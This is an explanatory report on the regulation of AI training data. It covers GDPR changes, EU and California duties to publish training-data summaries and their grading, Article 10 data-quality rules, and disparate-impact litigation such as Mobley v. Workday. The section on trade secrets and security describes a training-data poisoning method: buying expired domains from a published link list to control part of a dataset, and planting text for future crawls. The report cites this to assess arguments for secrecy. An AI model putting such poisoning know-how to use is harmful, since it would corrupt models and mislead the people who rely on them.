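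According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), the ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis and to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. It also concedes that current training practices make compliance technically difficult, and has raised the problem with the government. Its doubts about whether anyone can fully comply give it a reason to prefer pledges from companies to fines.

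Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), it disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages. They would have obtained the data when users connected an AI agent to their email or messaging accounts.

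The commission considers training on messages that an agent reads in a user's account a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, and noted that people who write to the account's owner don't know an agent is reading. After talks with the commission, the companies committed not to train on these messages. This protects people such as a friend who writes to the owner about a divorce, whom an opt-out setting could not help. Several companies also promised not to train on special categories of data, and talks on that are continuing. The commission's statement does not name the companies, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether they comply.

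### The proposed change to the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would add rules on AI training to the GDPR. According to the slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI if they adopt stronger safeguards and give people an unconditional right to opt out. The slides and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* both describe a separate amendment, Article 9(2)(k), which would create an exception for special categories of data that remain in a dataset or model despite efforts to avoid them.

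The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and renumbered the training provision as Article 88bis. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the package as a simplification, and it responds to a real problem. When Ireland asked the EDPB for its opinion in 2024, it noted that national regulators had no common position on AI models, and the rulings from Cologne and Rome show that the outcome of a case is still uncertain. The EDPB already accepts that scrapers can rely on legitimate interest, so supporters can argue that the provision mainly confirms existing practice and spares companies different answers in different countries.

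The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, objects in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would make companies' interests prevail automatically whenever they process data "in the context of AI". That would include data from decades ago and from people who were never their customers. It also objects that the Commission used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

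It is uncertain whether courts would read the provision so broadly, because legitimate interest has always involved weighing the company's interests against people's rights. The group's criticism of the safeguards is stronger. It says the Council's text refers to Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, which already apply to any processing. Article 21 gives a right to object only in certain circumstances, so Marta would lose the unconditional opt-out that the Commission had proposed.

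Some governments also had doubts. Latvia warned, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026), that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the EDPB and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor suggested improvements to the legitimate-interest provision.

The exception for special categories changed during the negotiations. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a Council draft from May 2026 excluded data that users type into prompts. Under that draft, a company that could not erase sensitive data without disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding a model, would have to protect the data from any further use. For Marta, the practical difficulty of unlearning would become a legal reason not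 to attempt it.

The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. It then has to agree on a final text with the Council, and the current rules apply until that text takes effect.

### The United States and Japan

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Around twenty states have their own privacy laws, but these mostly exempt information that is lawfully public. California's exemption also covers information that a person shared with someone who then published it, unless the person had restricted the audience. If Marta had told her neighbour about her illness without asking him to keep it to himself, and he had posted about it, a developer could probably use his post freely. The federal health privacy law would not help her, because it mainly binds healthcare providers and insurers.

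Since January 2025, California law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The state's privacy law can therefore cover a model that reproduces non-public data from customer records, but it usually does not cover one that reproduces a public forum post.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models built with personal data, a remedy that European regulators have seldom used. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. The company had misled people about when it used facial recognition and had kept the photos of users who deactivated their accounts. In 2022 the FTC ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built on data the company had collected from children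 without their parents' permission. In 2023 it issued a similar order to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters.

A deletion order takes away what a company gained by breaking the rules, which a fine may not do. It also makes unlearning unnecessary because the whole model is deleted. But these were specialized models that their owners could replace. Deleting a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and that other businesses depend on, would be much more drastic. The FTC's usual argument also requires a broken promise or an unfair practice, and a scraper has made no promise to Marta.

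Japan is more permissive than the EU about ordinary personal data but strict about medical history. A company that collects ordinary data mainly has to specify its purpose and make it known, with no balancing test. It needs consent to acquire someone's medical history, unless the person concerned, a government body, the press or certain other sources have already made it public. A neighbour's post does not count, so the law as written protects Marta better in Japan than in California.

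In June 2023 Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect such information without consent. It also told the company to reduce any that it collected anyway, and to delete or anonymize the rest before training. The EDPB recommended much the same sequence three years later. Japan may now be loosening its rules too. In January 2026 the regulator published plans to drop the consent requirement for data that companies use only to produce statistics, which would include some AI development.

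## Public disclosure of training data

Marta Lind can object to a developer's use of her data only if she knows that the developer copied the gardening forum, but the GDPR lets the developer's notice describe its data sources in general terms. Other rules require developers to describe their training data to the public, whether or not it concerns identifiable people. The EU has had such a rule since August 2025, and California since January 2026.

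### Datasheets for datasets

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and several colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits. The makers of a dataset would answer a standard list of questions, such as why they collected the data, whom it describes, how they cleaned it and which uses it does not suit.

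With this information, Marta could find out which developers had copied the forum and write to them. A hospital could check whether a model's training data included the languages its patients speak. If researchers found planted documents in one of Common Crawl's archives, they could identify the models trained on that archive. Auditors could examine CommonPool and LAION-5B only because their makers had published the lists of links. Outsiders can't examine the data behind most commercial models in this way.

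Datasheets were voluntary, as were model cards, which are similar documents for finished models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 44.2 percent of models had a card.

The largest developers also became more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources of text and their weights, but not what two collections of books contained. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5's training data in one sentence, which mentions public internet material, information from partners, and material from users and trainers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprints that sentence with similarly brief descriptions from Google and Mistral.

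### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty grew largely out of copyright disputes. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, but owners had no way to tell whether developers respected their opt-outs.

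The rule covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, including free and open-source ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that changes someone else's model enough to become its legal provider has to describe only the data it used for the change. All providers must use the Commission's template, a six-page form published on 24 July 2025.

| Section of the template | What the developer has to disclose |
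|---|---|
| General information | The provider and model, the types of content (text, images and so on), and the amount of each within broad ranges |
| List of data sources | Public and private datasets, scraped websites, data from users of the company's products, and synthetic data |
| Data processing | How the developer respected opt-outs from text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content |

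The Commission requires less detail about some sources than others, to protect trade secrets. For scraped data, developers must disclose their crawlers, the collection period and the top 10 percent of domains by volume of content. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A large company whose crawl reached as many domains as Common Crawl's did in August 2026 would list 3.3 million of them, while a small company would list 1,000. A quiet gardening forum could easily be missing from both lists. If it did appear, Marta would learn that the developer had copied something from the forum, but not whether it had copied the post about her. The list is more useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer scraped its site.

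Providers must publish a summary of the training data by the time they release a model, both on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps in the summary if they explain why, for instance that they no longer have the information.

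Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for developers with a turnover below 500 million euros, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

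### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort and Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz, of Mozilla, turned the template into 242 checks. The provider's name and its contact details, for example, are separate checks. An evaluator scores each item 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear, then weights the score by importance. Averaging these weighted scores gives a transparency grade, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which covers how easily people can find and understand the information.

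The grades measure the quality of each summary rather than its accuracy, because outsiders can't compare it with the training data. They are also stricter than the law, since the researchers treat optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who fill them in. One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the scores, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that two people scoring independently would agree.

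In January 2026 the team searched for summaries and found five, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary, for a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative called Apertus, scored 92.9 percent for transparency and 97.1 percent for usefulness. The makers of Bielik, a Polish model, used an optional field to mention that they had included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages of Poland with few speakers. Such details can help outsiders check coverage.

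The fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33.3 and 24.5 percent. Microsoft had not labelled it a legal summary, but it followed a similar structure. In response to the template's question about whether the developer used public datasets, the document stated that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

By early August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries of training data and thought another 20 were missing. In early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that should have had one but apparently did not. Google made 14 of the 46, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. Both counts are uncertain, because the lab may have missed some summaries and its preliminary list of missing ones leaves out prominent models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

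The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by December. The table compares some small developers of open models with some of the largest companies.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Small open developers** | | |
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France, Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
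| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 | B+ | C+ |
| **Large companies** | | |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft, MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |

All 17 graded training data summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. Developers who let anyone download a model's parameters are not always open about its training data. DeepSeek made the parameters of DeepSeek-V4 available for download, but its training data summary got a D+ on both measures.

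*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can write a good summary of their training data, well-funded companies can too. This answers complaints about the workload well, but the small teams often had an easier task. Bria AI, for instance, trained its 3.2 image model only on licensed data, which requires relatively little disclosure, and the grading ignores fields that do not apply. A company that trains on chats, licensed archives and its own crawls has more to explain. It also has more to protect, so the comparison does little to show whether its reasons for secrecy are good.

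### What the summaries leave out

The grades are low mostly because developers gave vague answers or left out information that the template explicitly requests. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. For example, Anthropic's summaries gave no information about scraped domains, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments.

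Most developers said they used Common Crawl but not which of its crawls, which would let people check whether a particular post was in the data. Some developers, including Mistral, also didn't name their own crawlers, and site owners need those names to write rules for the crawlers in robots.txt.

Other entries were too vague to be useful. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it used them on a particular model. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention child sexual abuse material. Google used one document for whole families of models, although the lab thought Google had trained the models in significantly different ways.

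The summaries were also hard to find. The lab found some by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for its sister model Sol. This could be legal if Sol is a modified version of Luna without significant differences in training data, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from three others, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

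### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, reports that the EU asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with its copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the EU had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The EU separately asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft and what access they give outside evaluators.

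The request about training data was therefore mainly a copyright inquiry. Euractiv's report mentions no questions about personal data or the groups and languages the data covers, although the Commission also intends the summaries to support data protection and non-discrimination. Companies must answer a formal request. If they do not, the Commission can send a second one and then fine them for failing to reply.

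The number of known summaries doubled between early August and early December. The requests may have contributed, but the lab also kept searching, and companies released new models that needed summaries. The lab reports that the AI Office is still investigating whether developers comply.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in September 2024, also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on their websites before offering Californians a new or substantially updated generative AI system. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022, whether free or paid. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but has no general exemption for small companies or open models.

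*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics that a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Developers must also state whether the datasets include personal information. Marta could then learn whether the data contained facts about someone, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works in which she could look for the gardener's post.

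The first disclosures were general. OpenAI described all its systems together and grouped the data into public material, information from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It said it began collecting data around 2018. Apart from the date and the synthetic data, the disclosure added little to the single sentence OpenAI had written about GPT-5. xAI also named only broad categories of data.

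AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. A legislative committee's analysis suggested that California could enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. It is unclear how much detail the state could demand, because AB 2013 requires a "high-level" summary.

xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making a company reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

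The First Amendment question depends largely on how strictly the courts review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, similar to factual information about a product, which governments can regulate more easily. California's attorney general defended that view on appeal, calling the disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supported the state, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that rules requiring accurate information about commercial products should face a more relaxed test.

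The federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the lawsuit continues. The constitutional claims remain undecided, and the duty to publish still applies.

### Trade secrets and security

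xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source, such as a little-known archive that improves a model's answers in one subject. California replied that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret that the law would make it publish.

Open Future goes further and argues that a properly completed EU summary would reveal no meaningful secrets, because all the large developers pretrain on nearly the same public data. That is a guess that outsiders can't check until the companies publish their lists of domains. But some of this information is already available, since site owners can often find the names of visiting crawlers in their logs. Developers probably gain more of their advantage from how they filter and mix data, and from post-training, than from their choice of sources. The template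 requires only broad ranges for the amount of each type of content, so a rival could not reconstruct the mix from a summary.

Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that companies may also withhold details of their training data to avoid lawsuits. The details of Anthropic's pirated library emerged in a court case. A developer may understandably fear that a summary would provide evidence against it, but that is a poor reason to withhold information from the people whose rights the summary is meant to protect.

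The security argument against disclosure is that attackers can use a list of sources to decide where to plant data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that this can be a real risk. Some domain names in the published link list of LAION-400M had expired, and for about $60 the researchers could have bought enough of them to control 0.01 percent of the dataset, or about 40,000 images.

That attack worked because everyone who uses LAION-400M downloads the images again. A developer that keeps its own copy of scraped text avoids this problem, although an attacker could still try to plant text for its next crawl. Keeping sources secret offers little protection against that, since anyone can guess that developers scrape large public sites, and Common Crawl's archives are open to all. The security argument for secrecy is stronger for a filter's exact rules, because an attacker who knew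 them could write text that gets through. The EU template requires only a description of the measures against illegal content, so developers can complete it without publishing those rules.

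## Legal duties on data quality and discrimination

A developer can publish a complete and honest summary of its training data and still sell a hiring tool that treats older applicants unfairly. Lawmakers have addressed this problem in two ways. Some rules set standards that a dataset must meet before anyone uses the system, as Article 10 of the EU AI Act does in detail. Others make a company liable for unequal results once the system is in use, regardless of its training data. The main example is the disparate impact doctrine in US discrimination law.

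### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. It binds the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the current wording. Training and testing data must be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will affect and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system.

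The provider must keep track of where the data came from, why it was first collected and how it was labelled. It must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The law singles out systems whose output influences their future input, as in predictive policing.

Providers must also state what they assume the data measures. The maker of the US health-risk score would have had to state that it was using cost to stand for illness. Someone might then have questioned that choice, but a reviewer could also have accepted it, since cost was the industry's usual label. Article 10 sets no limit on how far results may differ between groups and does not specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use.

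### Permission to use sensitive data

To test whether its hiring tool treats Black applicants worse, a provider has to know which applicants are Black. Race is one of the GDPR's special categories of personal data, so the provider needs an exception to use that information. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for sex or age bias faces fewer obstacles.

The original AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover an employer checking a tool it had bought, or the developer of a system outside the high-risk list. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which the EU handled separately from the proposed GDPR changes, came into force on 27 July 2026 and widened the exception. A new Article 4a extends it to these employers and developers, as long as the processing is strictly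 necessary and the biases could cause serious harm or illegal discrimination. The article does not require them to test for bias.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work for correcting bias. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, record their reasons for using it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. They also may not give other parties access to it, which could make it hard to hire an outside auditor. The deletion rule protects applicants, but a provider that retrains its model a year later may have to collect the same information again.

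The Omnibus also postponed Article 10, which was due to apply to hiring and credit tools from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) places the new high-risk deadlines in 2027 and 2028. The date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards explaining the requirements were not ready. Until the relevant deadline, providers can use the wider permission to test for bias, but Article 10 does not require them to.

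### What practitioners find difficult

*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine learning systems. The most common problem was missing values, which 43 percent reported. Poor documentation was named by 41 percent, privacy by 37 percent, incorrect values by 33 percent and biased data by 30 percent.

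In Wang and colleagues' study, respondents mentioned relevance 86 times as a priority when designing and collecting a dataset, but fairness only 23 times. This is a bad sign for compliance with Article 10, because an unrepresentative sample is easiest to fix at that stage. Teams that took steps to represent groups fairly were more likely to report biased data (a correlation of 0.58). The study does not conclude that the steps fail, and teams probably take them where they have already noticed bias.

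Practitioners who worked with their company's lawyers were familiar with 3.8 aspects of personal data law on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. The lawyers may not account for the whole difference, since large companies are more likely to have both lawyers and training. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts in late 2024, and nearly 30 percent worked for organizations with more than 1,000 employees, so practitioners at small companies may know less than these averages imply.

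### Disparate impact

US law prohibits employers from deliberately treating applicants worse because of race, sex, age or disability. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, an employer can also be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another, even if the harm was unintended. The Supreme Court established this doctrine in 1971 in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them.

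The person suing has to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. To defend the practice in a race or sex case, the employer must then show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. In an age case, the employer only has to show that the practice is based on a reasonable factor other than age.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination complaints, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organizations that receive federal money.

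An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so applicants can still sue. But they must now do so without the help of an agency that could investigate and demand a company's records. Losing that help matters more when software screens applicants than when a job requires a diploma, because rejected applicants often don't know that a program was involved.

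### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected for all of them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), he also alleges that one tool's algorithms were trained only on data about a company's existing employees, and so favoured people who resembled them.

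Workday was not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether the company could be sued. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, 2025). She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's software. The EEOC had supported Mobley (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025) before it stopped pursuing this kind of case.

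In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state. The plaintiffs then asked her to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

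Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from Workday does not include it.

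Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software is fair, because most people who join such a lawsuit were turned down. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age for all applicants. The matching outcomes do weaken the plaintiffs' case, though, because rejection alone cannot show that the software caused it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

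### Colorado and New York City

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required users to assess the systems' effects. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and drops the duty of care. It mainly requires companies to tell people when automated systems help make important decisions about them. After an unfavourable decision, people can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. These rights help someone whose record contains a mistake, but a person can't tell from one explanation that a system rejects their group more often than others.

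Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, tests a tool's results before someone sues. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

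impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation.

Compliance seems to be low. In early 2024, 155 student investigators working with Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have been covered, because the law applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or exempt.

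The state comptroller reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 after auditing the city's enforcement. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### One hiring tool under both approaches

Suppose a software company builds a tool that screens applicants for a supermarket chain with stores in Lyon and New York. It trains the tool on the chain's current staff, 10 percent of whom are 40 or over, and counts an employee as a success if they stayed for two years. In New York, the tool passes 360 of 1,200 younger applicants (30 percent) and 160 of 800 older ones (20 percent). The impact ratio is

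20 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.67

US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The difference of 10 percentage points is also about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. An older applicant would have good statistical evidence for a lawsuit, but the city's audit would not reveal the problem because Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity, not age.

Once Article 10 applies, the provider in the Lyon case would have to examine the data before selling the tool. It should notice that older people account for 10 percent of the training records but 40 percent of applicants. The table lists three other faults the tool could have.

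| Fault | Article 10 | Disparate-impact claim |
|---|---|---|
| Too few older workers in the training data | Should catch it before sale | Catches it if older applicants pass less often and someone sues |
| Staying two years is a poor measure of doing the job well | May catch it, since the provider must state the assumption | Catches it only if the error hurts one protected group more |
| The chain adds a filter that rejects people with career gaps, which hurts women | Misses it, because the provider's data is not at fault | Catches it unless the chain can justify the filter |
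| The tool misreads the applications of 12 people from a small ethnic minority | Should catch it if the provider tests for that group | Probably misses it, because 12 people are too few for reliable statistics |

The chain would also be liable for using the career-gap filter in Lyon. EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, so a rejected applicant there could sue.

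### What "representative" means

Companies can reasonably object that "representative" has no fixed meaning. Older people might make up 10 percent of the supermarket's current staff, 40 percent of its applicants and 55 percent of the local workforce, and its data could match any of these groups. Article 10 narrows the choice by referring to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For a hiring tool, that means applicants, so a dataset that only matches current staff would not meet the requirement. The applicant pool can also be distorted if older people have stopped applying to a chain that rarely hires them.

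Matching the percentages also doesn't guarantee enough examples from each group. In a sample of 2,000 records, a group that makes up 0.6 percent of applicants would have only 12. Tomar left out any group with fewer than 25 test records because estimates for groups that small are unstable. A provider would need to collect extra records from that group, which would make the dataset less representative in the ordinary sense but more useful for checking the tool.

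Yalta and Yalta argue that organizations lack a systematic way to choose and justify their mix of data. They propose that regulators cap overall risk and also set a minimum or maximum share for particular categories of data. This would give companies a clear target, but the categories are types of data, not groups of people, so regulators would still have to decide, for example, how many older applicants a dataset needs.

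### When demographic data is missing

An audit cannot compare groups if nobody recorded who belongs to them, a problem the plaintiffs face in the Workday case. Partial records may be enough, however. In Tomar's tests, hiding some labels during training changed the recommended remedy in 37.3 percent of comparisons, while a plain rerun changed it in 53.8 percent, although the rerun also drew a different sample of people.

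Likewise, if only a quarter of the New York applicants in the supermarket example gave their age, and they were typical of the rest, the auditor would have data on 300 younger and 200 older people. The 10-point gap would still be about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The calculation fails if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Older applicants who expect discrimination may be the least willing to give their age. A company that never asks for it will have no figures to disclose in court.
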